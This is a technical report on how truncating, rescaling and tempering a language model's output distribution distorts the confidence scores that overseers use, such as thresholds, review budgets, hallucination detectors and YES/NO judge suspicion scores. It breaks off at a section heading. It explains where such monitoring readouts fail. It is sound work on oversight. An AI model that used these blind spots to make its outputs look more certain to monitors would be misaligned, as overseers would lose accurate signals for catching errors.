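# How truncating and renormalizing output distributions distorts confidence readouts used for oversight

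## What is a confidence readout, and where is the distribution cut?

A confidence readout is a number that people compute from a language model's output probabilities in order to judge how certain the model is of what it has written. Large language models write text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and it comes from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. At every step the model gives each entry a raw score, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

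pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. A sampler, which is ordinary software outside the neural network, draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and then the next step begins.

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it becomes inconveniently small for long answers. Most interfaces therefore report log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, which can be added instead of multiplied. A log-probability of 0 corresponds to a probability of 1, −0.69 to about 0.5, and −4.6 to about 0.01.

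Suppose a model has to continue the words "The meeting is on", and suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that its vocabulary has only six tokens. It gives Monday a probability of 0.40, Tuesday 0.25, Wednesday 0.15, Thursday 0.10, Friday 0.06 and Saturday 0.04. An overseer can read several scores off this distribution:

- The top probability is 0.40.
- The margin is the gap between the first and second tokens, here 0.15. Its logarithmic cousin is the log-odds, ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, which is exactly the difference between the two logits.
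- The entropy is the expected negative log-probability, −Σ p ln p, measured here in nats (units of the natural logarithm). It comes to 1.53. It would be 0 if one token had all the probability, and ln 6 = 1.79 if all six were equally likely.

All of these describe a single token. For a whole answer, the usual score is the average log-probability. A developer's post in *Is there a way to receive the top_p probabilities?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, shows the older model GPT-4o mini beginning a haiku about a kitten with "Soft paws on". The three tokens had log-probabilities of −0.89, −0.04 and −1.77, which sum to −2.70, so the model had about a 6.7% chance of producing that exact opening. The average is −0.90. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long answers from looking uncertain just because they are long. Some people prefer the perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative average.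 Here it is 2.46, meaning that the model was on average about as undecided as if choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

### What overseers do with the scores

In this report, an overseer is anyone who decides which outputs to release, check or block, such as a developer, an outside auditor or a safety team inside a laboratory. The most common way to decide is to set a threshold. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived tutorial, describes a system that tags news headlines by topic, accepts a tag when its probability is high enough and sends the rest to a person. For a headline about a tennis champion playing in a symphony orchestra, GPT-4o mini assigned a probability of 97.23% to "Art" and 1.39% to "Sports".

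The same tutorial shows two problems with reading confidence from token probabilities. In one test, a model had to say whether an article held enough information to answer a question. For two questions that the article only partly covered, the model answered "False" with 99.14% probability and "True" with 99.59%. A high probability means the model is settled on its answer, but the answer can still be wrong. The second problem appears in the printed output, though the tutorial does not comment on it. For a headline about a smartphone, the two most likely tokens both printed as "Technology", presumably with different spacing, so the margin between the top two tokens may not measure the model's preference between different answers.

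Scores can also be the input to a trained detector. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) trains a small neural network to detect hallucinations, meaning statements that are false or unsupported by the given material. The network classifies a response from the sequence of the twenty largest log-probabilities at each token, without using the text. An overseer can also use a second model as a judge. The judge is given the first model's output and a fixed question, such as whether the output is harmful, and the overseer uses its probability of answering YES as a suspicion score.

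### Calibration and ranking

How much a distorted score matters depends on how the overseer uses it. The table lists five answers, each with the model's stated confidence and whether the answer was right. The last column shows their scores after a distortion that raises every score without changing the order.

| Answer | Outcome | Confidence | Inflated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.95 | 0.99 |
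| B | right | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| C | wrong | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| D | right | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| E | wrong | 0.55 | 0.86 |

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. About nine in ten of the answers it gives a confidence of 0.9 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If we use two bins split at 0.8, A, B and C fall in the upper bin, with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.67, a gap of 0.23. D and E fall in the lower bin, with an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.50, a gap of 0.10. The ECE is 3/5 × 0.23 + 2/5 × 0.10 = 0.18. After inflation, all five answers fall in the upper bin, with an average confidence of 0.94 and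 an accuracy of 0.60, so the ECE rises to 0.34.

Ranking depends only on whether right answers tend to score above wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs, and the right answer scores higher in five of them. The exception is the pair in which D, a right answer, scores below C, a wrong one. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, in both columns, while random guessing would get 0.5. The detector that Shapiro and colleagues trained reaches 0.72 on their test set, against 0.56 for guessing from the length of the response.

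Suppose the overseer releases any answer that scores above 0.80 and sends the rest to a reviewer. With the original scores, D and E go to the reviewer. With the inflated scores, every answer is released, including the two wrong ones, C and E. If the overseer instead has a fixed budget to review the two least certain answers, D and E go to the reviewer under either set of scores. The reviewer catches the error in E, but C is still released, as it was with the threshold and the original scores. A fixed budget therefore works without calibrated scores as long as they rank the answers well, but a fixed threshold requires calibration.

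The inflation in the table is mild because it preserved the order of the answers by confidence. Cutting a distribution can change that order, because the amount of probability removed varies between answers.

### Three rules for cutting

Truncation keeps some tokens of a distribution and discards the rest. The total probability of the discarded tokens is the tail mass, ε. Renormalization divides the kept probabilities by their sum, 1 − ε, so that they add up to one again. There are three common rules for choosing which tokens to keep.

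Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens, however the probability is spread. Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the likeliest token and stops once the running total reaches p. The token that carries the total to p or past it stays in. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API*, a reference page, gives the case of three tokens at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with p = 0.5: the first two stay, the third goes. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, so its bar rises when the model is sure and drops when it is not. Applied to the meeting example, with renormalization, the three rules give this:

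| Token | Model | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.85 | Min-p, fraction 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Tuesday | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Wednesday | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.17 | – |
| Thursday | 0.10 | – | 0.11 | – |
| Friday | 0.06 | – | – | – |
| Saturday | 0.04 | – | – | – |
| Tail mass ε | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Every column is based on the same original probability for Monday, but an overseer who saw only the last column would think the model was fairly confident in that prediction.

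### Four places where the cut happens

Probability can be lost at four points between the model and the person reading the score.

The sampler is the oldest place where the distribution is cut. Developers cut it before drawing a token because the long tail contains many unlikely tokens, and over a long text a few of them would be drawn and spoil the text. This cut also affects what an overseer sees when they only compare several answers to the same question and never look at a probability.

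The interface also cuts the distribution when it reports probabilities, independently of the sampler's cut. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its older chat interface, a developer can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though the response may contain fewer. Twenty is the common limit, which is one reason Shapiro and colleagues built their detector around it. In the haiku example, the developer set top-p to 0.5 and still received 20 tokens at each position. The developer then applied the top-p rule to those lists by hand to find which tokens the sampler had been choosing among. At the first position there were two, "Soft" and one other, each with a reported probability of 0.41 but a probability of 0.50 for the sampler. At the second, only "Paws" remained, and its probability rose from 0.96 to 1. At the third, three tokens remained,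 and the probability of "On" rose from 0.17 to 0.29. An overseer therefore has to establish first whether an interface reports probabilities from before or after the sampler's adjustments.

A reported list of this kind is useful because it hasn't been rescaled yet, so readers can see how much probability is missing. The twenty probabilities for the third token add up to 0.98, which leaves out about 0.02. Analysts often rescale the list afterwards in their code. For example, one input to the HALT detector is the entropy of the top twenty probabilities after renormalization.

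Label-set normalization keeps only the probabilities of a list of permitted answers and rescales them to sum to 1. Unlike top-k, it ignores rank. The overseer of a YES/NO judge usually divides the probability of YES by the combined probability of YES and NO. If YES has 0.06, NO has 0.02 and the remaining 0.92 is on openings such as "I" or "The", the judge's score is 0.75, computed from 8% of the distribution. Developers can impose the same restriction during generation. OpenAI's interface accepts a bias of up to plus or minus 100 on chosen logits, which is enough to ban or force a token, and Google's has a mode that restricts the output to a list of categories.

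The last place the distribution is cut is in the display of a lens readout. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the intermediate state at any layer into a distribution over tokens, as though the model produced its output at that point. This lets them see how a prediction forms. The full distributions for every layer and position will not fit on a page, so the display typically lists only a few top tokens per layer. In early layers, where the distribution can be very flat, those tokens may hold little of the probability.

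### What outsiders can obtain in December 2026

Staff at the company that runs a model can record the whole distribution, but everyone else sees only what the interface returns. According to a 2026 O'Reilly article, republished from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, Google returns log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never returned any, though the claims about Google and OpenAI need amending.

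The article overgeneralizes about OpenAI. The original GPT-5 rejected requests for log-probabilities, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accepted them with reasoning switched off, and the GPT-6 family follows the same rule. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless its reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering, is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so they provide no log-probabilities. The guide doesn't list GPT-6.2 Astra. Where log-probabilities are available, they describe an answer given without reasoning, and the same model may well give a different answer, with different certainty, when reasoning is on.

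Google still documents log-probabilities for Gemini, but developers report that its newest models don't return them. The company launched the feature on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025, and Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* recommended it for "confident classification". Google Cloud's reference page still lists between 1 and 20 candidates per token. But in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's forum, developers describe requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro that used to work and then began failing with a message that the model does not support the feature. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt tried both of Google's interfaces and got no log-probabilities from either. A reply in that thread said that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this is intended. The reply does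 not identify its writer as a Google employee, though the error message is consistent with it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash still worked for J_Kvt. A user in the other thread reported that 2.5 had stopped working too, and since September 18, 2026, Google has limited the 2.5 models in its Gemini API to people who had actively used them before. LossFunctionary found, when moving a program to Google's newer Interactions interface, that it has no field for log-probabilities (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*). None of these threads covers Gemini 4, and the reference page does not say which models support the parameter, so it is unclear whether Gemini 4 does.

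O'Reilly's article is the only source for the claim about Anthropic. It also gives a likely motive for restricting log-probabilities. They make distillation (training a rival model to imitate the original) easier, because the rival can learn more from each output.

It is also getting harder for outsiders to see where the sampler cuts the distribution. In July 2026 Google deprecated the temperature, top-p and top-k settings in its Gemini API, and the GPT-6 guide tells developers to remove temperature and top-p whenever reasoning is on. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, sharpening the distribution when it is below 1 and flattening it when it is above 1. An overseer who compares repeated answers from such a model can no longer set the cut that shaped them.

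Models with downloadable weights are the exception, because anyone who runs one can save the full distribution at every step and every layer. But many people rent these models from hosting companies, which may also limit how many alternatives they report. DeepInfra, for example, reports between 1 and 20 per token.

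## What does cutting and rescaling do to the numbers?

Suppose a model partway through an open-ended sentence gives one token a probability of 0.30. Nineteen others share a further 0.30 equally, and 10,000 rare tokens share the last 0.40. An overseer keeps the top twenty tokens and rescales their probabilities by dividing each by their sum, 0.60.

| Score | Full distribution | Top 20, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
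| Top probability | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Margin over the second token | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Log-odds, first against second | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Entropy (nats) | 5.66 | 2.17 |
| Number of equally likely tokens with the same entropy | 286 | 8.7 |

Both columns describe the same model, but cutting and rescaling make a choice among the equivalent of 286 tokens look like a choice among nine. Only the log-odds are unchanged. The tail in this example is heavy. At most positions in real text it is far lighter, but the same formulas apply.

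### Every kept probability grows by the same factor

The rescaled probability of a kept token is

p̃ᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − ε)

This is the conditional probability of token i, given that the token comes from the kept set. The 0.50 in the table is therefore correct for a sampler that makes the same cut, which will draw the first token half the time. An overseer who reads 0.50 as the model's own probability is mistaken, because the calculation leaves out the 40% of probability that the model assigns to tokens outside the kept set.

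The factor 1/(1 − ε) is 1.01 when ε is 0.01, 1.25 when it is 0.20 and 1.67 when it is 0.40. It has no upper limit, so a severe enough cut can raise any top probability to 1. *Top-b* (2026), which proposes a cutting rule based on a band of probabilities just below the top one, reports that a model given the prompt "2+2=" put 39.75% on "4". The new rule kept only that token, so its rescaled probability was 1. Top-p with p = 0.9 kept fourteen tokens, which would put "4" at 0.44 or a little less. The harsher cut is arguably better for generating text, since it removes any risk of drawing "5", but the rescaled probability of 1 is badly wrong as a confidence readout, because the model had about 60% of its probability on other tokens.

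Log-odds escape all this because the factor is common to every kept token and cancels when we divide one by another:

ln(p̃ᵢ / p̃ⱼ) = ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ

The difference between two logits does not depend on the rest of the vocabulary, so it does not change under any cut that keeps both tokens. The margin is a difference between probabilities, so rescaling increases it by the same factor as the probabilities themselves.

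How far apart are the two distributions as wholes? Two standard measures give an answer that depends on ε alone. The total variation distance is the largest disagreement between two distributions about the probability of any event. Rescaling moves a total of ε from the discarded tokens to the kept ones, so the distance is exactly ε. In the example it is 0.40, and the event in question is that the next token falls outside the top twenty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, averaged over draws from the first. Here the ratio p̃ᵢ/pᵢ is 1/(1 − ε) for every kept token, so the average is immediate:

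KL(p̃ ‖ p) = −ln(1 − ε)

This divergence is 0.51 nats in the example and close to ε when the tail is small. The divergence in the opposite direction is infinite because the cut distribution gives zero probability to tokens that had nonzero probability before the cut.

### How much entropy goes missing

The loss of entropy depends on more than ε. To see what else matters, split the draw of a token into two stages. The first stage settles whether the token comes from the kept set (the head) or from the tail, and the second picks a token within that group. The first stage is a biased coin, with entropy

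H₂(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

This is at most 0.69 nats, when ε is one half. The second stage adds the entropy within the head for a share 1 − ε of the draws, and the entropy within the tail for the remaining ε:

H = H₂(ε) + (1 − ε) H(head) + ε H(tail)

The identity is exact. A head token's log-probability is ln(1 − ε) plus the logarithm of its rescaled probability, and a tail token's log-probability is ln ε plus the logarithm of its share of the tail. Averaging these log-probabilities over all tokens and collecting terms gives the identity.

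The entropy of a rescaled top-k list is H(head), so the overseer sees only one of the three quantities that make up the full entropy. In the example, the three terms of the full entropy are 0.673, 0.60 × 2.165 = 1.299 and 0.40 × 9.210 = 3.684, which add up to 5.66. Nearly two-thirds of that total comes from tokens that are negligible individually, with a probability of 0.00004 each.

Meng, Zhao and Run (2026), in *AdaKP*, use the rescaled top-20 entropy to choose hints for a model's training problems: the more a hint lowers the entropy, the higher it scores. Their supplement derives the error from the identity by subtracting H(head) from both sides:

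H − H(head) = H₂(ε) + ε (H(tail) − H(head))

The entropy of the tail cannot exceed ln|V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size, and the entropy of the head cannot be negative. The error is therefore at most H₂(ε) + ε ln|V|. In the example, which has a vocabulary of 10,020 tokens, this bound is 4.36 nats and the actual error is 3.49 nats.

With a realistic vocabulary, the bound is loose even for a light tail. At ε = 0.05 and 150,000 tokens, it allows an error of 0.79 nats. As Meng and colleagues point out, the second term alone is about 0.6 nats, more than the typical entropy difference between two of their hints, so the bound can't guarantee that the cut leaves the hints in the right order. The bound also relies on very little that is specific to truncation. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) cites a general inequality under which the entropies of any two distributions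 at total variation distance d differ by at most H₂(d) + d ln(|V| − 1). Setting d = ε gives almost the same bound.

Cutting and rescaling can change the order of the answers. At a second position, one token has a probability of 0.40 and nineteen others share the remaining 0.60, so keeping twenty tokens doesn't change these probabilities.

| | Top probability, full | Top probability, rescaled | Entropy, full | Entropy, rescaled |
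|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail (main example) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 5.66 | 2.17 |
| No tail | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

By both scores, the heavy-tailed position is the less certain of the two on the full distributions but the more certain after the cut. An overseer with time to review only one would therefore check the wrong position. This is worse than the uniform inflation of scores in the five-answer table earlier, which made a fixed threshold unreliable but did not change which items a fixed review budget would cover.

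Reversals occur only when tails differ a lot between positions, and in some data they differ little. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared entropy from the top twenty tokens with exact entropy and found a correlation of 0.999. The ordering was therefore nearly perfect across the data as a whole, though there could still be large errors at a few positions. The correlation would also be just as high if every top-twenty entropy were too low by the same amount or proportion.

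### Why entropy falls when the kept tokens are the likeliest

The upper bound limits the size of the error but doesn't give its sign. The sign follows from majorization, which orders distributions by how concentrated they are. *Tight Bounds on the Rényi Entropy via Majorization* (Sason, 2018) defines it through running totals. We sort each distribution's probabilities from largest to smallest, pad the shorter list with zeros if one distribution has fewer tokens, and add up the probabilities in order. If the running total of q is at least as large as that of p at every rank, q majorizes p. A distribution with all its probability on one token majorizes all others, and all others majorize the uniform distribution.

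A rescaled top-k distribution always majorizes the original, which means that its running total, added up from the most probable token down, is at least as large at every rank. Up to rank k, the running total is the original one divided by 1 − ε, the share of probability kept, so it can't be smaller. From rank k onward it is 1, the most any running total can reach. In the main example, rescaling raises the running total from 0.30 to 0.50 at the first rank, from 0.44 to 0.74 at the tenth, and from 0.60 to 1 at the twentieth.

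When a distribution q majorizes a less concentrated distribution p, a finite series of steps turns q into p. Each step either moves two entries closer together while keeping their total fixed, or swaps them. Bruno and Vaccaro (2024) review this classical result in *A Note on Equivalent Conditions for Majorization*. Neither kind of step can lower a measure of uncertainty of the form Σ φ(pᵢ), where φ is concave (its graph bends downward). The measure is therefore at least as high for p as for q, a property called Schur-concavity. *Majorization precursors to supermodularity and subadditivity on the majorization lattice* (2026) applies this result to Shannon entropy, for which φ(x) = −x ln x.

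It covers many other measures as well. One is the probability that two independent draws produce different tokens, 1 − Σ pᵢ², which falls from 0.91 to 0.74 in the example. Sason extends the conclusion to the Rényi entropies, a family that includes Shannon entropy and has an adjustable order α:

H_α = ln(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

As the order rises, likely tokens count for more and rare ones for less. The formula is defined as a limit at order 1, where it becomes Shannon entropy, and at infinity.

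| Order | What it depends on | Full distribution | Top 20, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | how many tokens are possible | 9.21 | 3.00 |
| 1 | Shannon entropy | 5.66 | 2.17 |
| 2 | how often two draws agree | 2.36 | 1.34 |
| ∞ | the top probability alone | 1.20 | 0.69 |

All four measures fall, but by very different amounts. An overseer who switches to another entropy of this kind will still get a reading that is too low.

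The drop in Shannon entropy also has a lower bound. Bruno and Vaccaro give the inequality H(p) ≥ H(q) + KL(q ‖ p) for any q that majorizes p. The divergence from above is −ln(1 − ε), so entropy drops by at least that much.

This minimum follows from the definition of entropy as the average of −ln pᵢ, which is larger for less likely tokens. Discarding the least likely tokens removes the largest values, so the average of the rest cannot be higher than before. Rescaling then lowers every remaining value by −ln(1 − ε), so entropy falls by at least that much. In the example, discarding tokens takes the average from 5.66 to 2.68, and rescaling takes it to 2.17. If all tokens were equally likely, discarding some would leave the average unchanged, and entropy would fall by exactly the minimum.

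This shows that Meng and colleagues are too cautious. They prove that rescaled entropy cannot exceed the true entropy when ε ≤ 1/L, where L is the number of kept tokens, so the guarantee holds up to ε = 0.05 when twenty tokens are kept. They remark that it can exceed the true entropy at larger ε, and give the example of a nearly uniform head with a heavy tail concentrated on one token. A top-L cut cannot produce that combination. If twenty kept tokens have probability 0.03 each and a single token outside the kept set has the remaining 0.40, that token is the most likely in the vocabulary, so the cut would have kept it.

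The gap in their argument comes from a step that drops the term ε H(tail), and restoring it removes the condition on ε:

1. No discarded token is likelier than the least likely kept one, whose probability is at most (1 − ε)/L.
2. Dividing by ε, no token's share of the tail exceeds (1 − ε)/(Lε). The entropy of the tail is therefore at least ln(Lε/(1 − ε)).
3. The entropy of the head is at most ln L, the value for L equal probabilities.
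4. Substituting both into the formula for the error leaves H₂(ε) + ε ln(ε/(1 − ε)), which simplifies to −ln(1 − ε).

The minimum is the same as before, but it now holds for every ε. Meng and colleagues' caution does not weaken their results, since they report tails of about 0.05 or less on their own data.

All of this requires the kept tokens to be the most likely ones. Top-k, top-p and min-p meet this condition because each keeps every token down to some rank, but label-set normalization can keep unlikely tokens and drop likely ones. Suppose an overseer wants a choice between A and B, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.05 and some other word 0.90. The full distribution has an entropy of only 0.39 nats because most of the probability is on one word. Keeping only A and B and rescaling gives each 0.50, which raises the entropy to 0.69, the maximum for two options, and makes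 a confident model look completely undecided. If A had 0.09 and B had 0.01, the rescaled entropy would be 0.33, and the model would look fairly sure of A, an answer it was very unlikely to give. With an arbitrary kept set, the rescaled entropy can therefore be too high or too low.

Conditions other than rank can also determine the sign of the entropy change. *Entropic analogues of Grünbaum's inequality* (2026) studies continuous distributions, where a cut removes everything beyond a point on the line, however likely it was. It proves that the cut never raises the entropy if the density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm bends downward everywhere, as a bell curve's does. Tokens have no natural order along a line, so for a language model the condition has to be about rank.

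### Censored and truncated data

Statisticians distinguish censored data from truncated data. If engineers stop a test of light bulbs after 1,000 hours with twelve bulbs still burning, their data are censored. They know how many bulbs were left but not when those bulbs would have failed. If someone had removed the longest-lasting bulbs before the engineers saw the batch and kept no count, the data would be truncated, and the engineers wouldn't even know how many bulbs were missing.

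In these terms, a list of the twenty largest raw probabilities is censored data, even though language-model engineers call the cut a truncation. The cut removes the identities and individual probabilities of the tail tokens, but the listed probabilities add up to 0.60, so the missing probability, ε, must be 0.40. Rescaling turns the list into truncated data by removing ε too, since the new probabilities add up to 1 whatever ε was.

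Overseers often have censored data and discard the extra information themselves by rescaling. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka, Garnier, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025) say that OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, typically compute log-probabilities from the raw logits. Meng and colleagues get their lists from vLLM, and their own formula rescales them. Moslonka and colleagues leave the probabilities unchanged and add up the entropy terms of the listed tokens.

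In the main example, suppose the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and the overseer can see only the top twenty. With the raw list, the overseer knows ε and can compute the first two terms of the entropy identity, which add up to 1.97 nats. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this sum as a lower bound on the true entropy. The sum treats the whole tail as a single token, so it is exact only if the tail really is one token.

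The bound is weak here, lower even than the rescaled entropy of 2.17, but the ranking improves it. No tail token can be more likely than the least likely token on the list, which has a probability of 0.0158, so the missing 0.40 of probability must be spread over at least 26 tokens. By the second step of the argument above, the tail's entropy is at least ln(0.40/0.0158) = 3.23. It is at most 11.92, the entropy of an even spread over the whole remaining vocabulary. The true entropy therefore lies between 3.27 and 6.74 nats.

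An overseer who sees only the rescaled list knows only that the entropy is between 2.17 and 11.9, which is practically the maximum for the vocabulary. The same twenty numbers could come from a model with no tail or from one with almost all its probability in the tail. For the same reason, a top probability listed as 0.50 could have been 0.50, 0.30 or 0.01 before the list was cut and rescaled.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, express the same loss in terms of logits. Adding one constant to the logits of all the kept tokens changes the tail mass but not the kept tokens' log-odds relative to each other, so the rescaled list stays the same. In their example, four of twelve tokens are kept, with rescaled probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Lowering the four logits by ln 6 triples the tail mass, from 0.20 to 0.60, and halves the true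 top probability, from 0.40 to 0.20.

An overseer who took a fresh top four after the change would see different tokens in the list, because the eight outside tokens would then average 0.075 each, higher than the probabilities of two of the kept tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a tail of 0.60 could be spread so thinly that every token in it stays below the kept ones, and the lists before and after the change would then be identical.

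The one way to recover ε from a rescaled list requires the model's weights. A model computes all its logits from a single internal vector of d numbers, so the logits cannot vary independently. Someone with the output weights and the rescaled probabilities of d + 1 tokens can generally solve for that vector and rebuild the whole distribution. Khanbayov and Kurban did this for seven open models whose d ranged from 2,048 to 8,192. For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the recovery took 4,097 tokens. A list of twenty tokens gives 19 equations for 4,096 unknowns, too few to solve for the vector. Someone who holds the weights can usually run the model and save the full distribution instead.

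Khanbayov and Kurban's main concern is distillation, where the missing ε affects how a model learns. Developers often train a small model (the student) to match the rescaled top-k probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). Rescaling doesn't make up for the missing mass, as some have assumed, because a training objective that depends only on log-odds within the kept set does not constrain the student's tail mass. Khanbayov and Kurban trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to match an 8-billion-parameter one on 256 kept tokens. The teacher's average tail mass was 0.022. The student's ended at 0.078, compared with 0.047 for a student trained on the full distribution. The gap between the students shrank about fourfold when the training also rewarded predicting the actual next token, as standard recipes do.

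A student can therefore closely match its teacher's rescaled list and still put a different amount of probability on the remaining tokens. A common alternative to rescaling is to keep the tail as one extra category, and the choice affects how certain the trained model becomes. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) compared the two methods. When the student's own top k tokens were kept, rescaling left the student's entropy roughly the same for any k early in training, while the extra category raised it more as k got smaller. When the teacher's top k tokens were kept, the early pattern was reversed.

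## What does temperature do, and does the order of steps matter?

Temperature divides every logit by the same number T before softmax. With β = 1/T, the new probabilities are

qᵢ = exp(βzᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βzⱼ) = pᵢ^β / Σⱼ pⱼ^β

The two forms are equal because each token's logit differs from its log-probability by the same constant, which cancels. Someone who has only the probabilities can therefore still apply a temperature exactly, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*.

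At temperature T, the log-odds between tokens i and j are ln(qᵢ/qⱼ) = (zᵢ − zⱼ)/T. Truncating and renormalizing leaves the log-odds between kept tokens unchanged, but temperature divides them all by T, so T = 0.5 doubles them and T = 2 halves them. Their signs don't change, so tokens within a distribution stay in the same order.

The table applies this to the main example, in which one token has a probability of 0.30, nineteen share 0.30 and 10,000 share 0.40.

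| Temperature | Top probability, full | Top probability, 20 kept | Tail mass beyond 20 | Entropy, full | Entropy, 20 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0002 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 5.66 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 9.11 | 2.88 |

At T = 0.5 the formula squares each probability, which leaves the rare tokens with so little that cutting them makes no visible difference. At T = 2 it takes square roots, so the top token's 0.30 becomes 0.55 and a rare token's 0.00004 becomes 0.006. With 10,000 such rare tokens, they hold almost all of the probability once the numbers are rescaled to sum to 1. Keeping only twenty tokens then multiplies the top token's probability by about 23.

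In general, truncation matters most at high temperature. Mattei and Loureiro cite a 1965 theorem by Marshall and Olkin that the distribution at a lower temperature majorizes the one at a higher temperature. As temperature rises, the combined probability of the top k tokens therefore never increases, so the tail beyond them never shrinks. Shannon entropy, the Rényi entropies and the other measures covered by majorization never decrease.

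### How fast entropy changes

The rate has a short formula. Write Z for the sum Σ exp(βzⱼ) and E[z] for the average logit, weighted by the tempered probabilities. Since ln qᵢ = βzᵢ − ln Z, the entropy is

H = ln Z − βE[z]

Now increase β slightly. The first term rises at the rate E[z]. The product βE[z] rises at the rate E[z] plus β times the rate at which the average logit itself rises. The two E[z] terms cancel. The average logit rises at a rate equal to the variance of the logits, because each token's probability changes at the rate qᵢ(zᵢ − E[z]), which moves probability from low logits to high ones. This leaves

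dH/dβ = −β Var(z)

If all logits are equal, their variance is zero and temperature has no effect. In the main example at T = 1, the variance is 14.6 on the full distribution and 2.2 on the twenty kept tokens. Raising the temperature by 1% therefore adds about 0.15 nats to the true entropy but only 0.02 to the entropy of the rescaled list. An overseer who watches the rescaled list will underestimate how much a temperature change has affected the model's output.

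You can't tell from a low entropy reading which operation lowered the entropy. In the example, setting T to 0.77 lowers the entropy to 2.17, the same as cutting to twenty tokens, but the top token's probability is 0.66 instead of 0.50. Mattei and Loureiro review another classical result, that the tempered distribution is the closest to the original in KL divergence among all distributions with the same entropy. Its divergence is 0.39 nats, compared with 0.51 for the cut.

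### Temperature can reorder answers

Keeping the order of tokens within each distribution doesn't keep the order between distributions. Suppose position A has two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and position B has one token at 0.40 and sixty at 0.01 each.

| | Top probability, T = 1 | Top probability, T = 0.5 | Entropy, T = 1 | Entropy, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
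| Position B | 0.40 | 0.96 | 3.13 | 0.30 |

Position A is more certain than B at T = 1 but less certain at T = 0.5, by both scores, even though no tokens have been discarded. The top probability equals 1/(1 + Σ rⱼ^β), where β = 1/T and rⱼ is the ratio of each rival's probability to the top one's. Halving the temperature therefore squares each ratio. A's single ratio falls only from 0.82 to 0.67, while B's sixty ratios of 0.025 shrink until they sum to about 0.04. An overseer with a fixed review budget would check B at T = 1 and A at T = 0.5. Because temperature can change the ranking of positions in this way, it can change AUROC as well as calibration.

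Temperature does not change the rankings that two scores give. If only two answers are possible, the top probability depends only on their log-odds, and dividing every log-odds by the same T keeps their order. For the same reason, the log-odds of the first token against the second rank B above A at every temperature (at T = 1, they are 3.69 for B and 0.20 for A).

Lowering the temperature doesn't always lower the entropy of whole texts. A sampler applies temperature to one token at a time, because applying it to complete texts would require summing over every text the model could write. Mattei and Loureiro construct a toy model that writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is close to a coin flip, and after a 0, it is almost certainly another 0. Lowering the temperature from T = 0.5 to T = 0.1 makes the first token more likely to be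 1, so the coin flip happens more often and the entropy of the pair rises from 1.05 to 1.08 nats.

That is a small rise, but if the 1 led to a choice among 1,000 equally likely tokens, the same temperature change would raise the entropy from 4.3 to 4.8. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how often real models behave this way. The possibility matters for overseers who compare repeated answers instead of reading probabilities.

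### Cutting before or after

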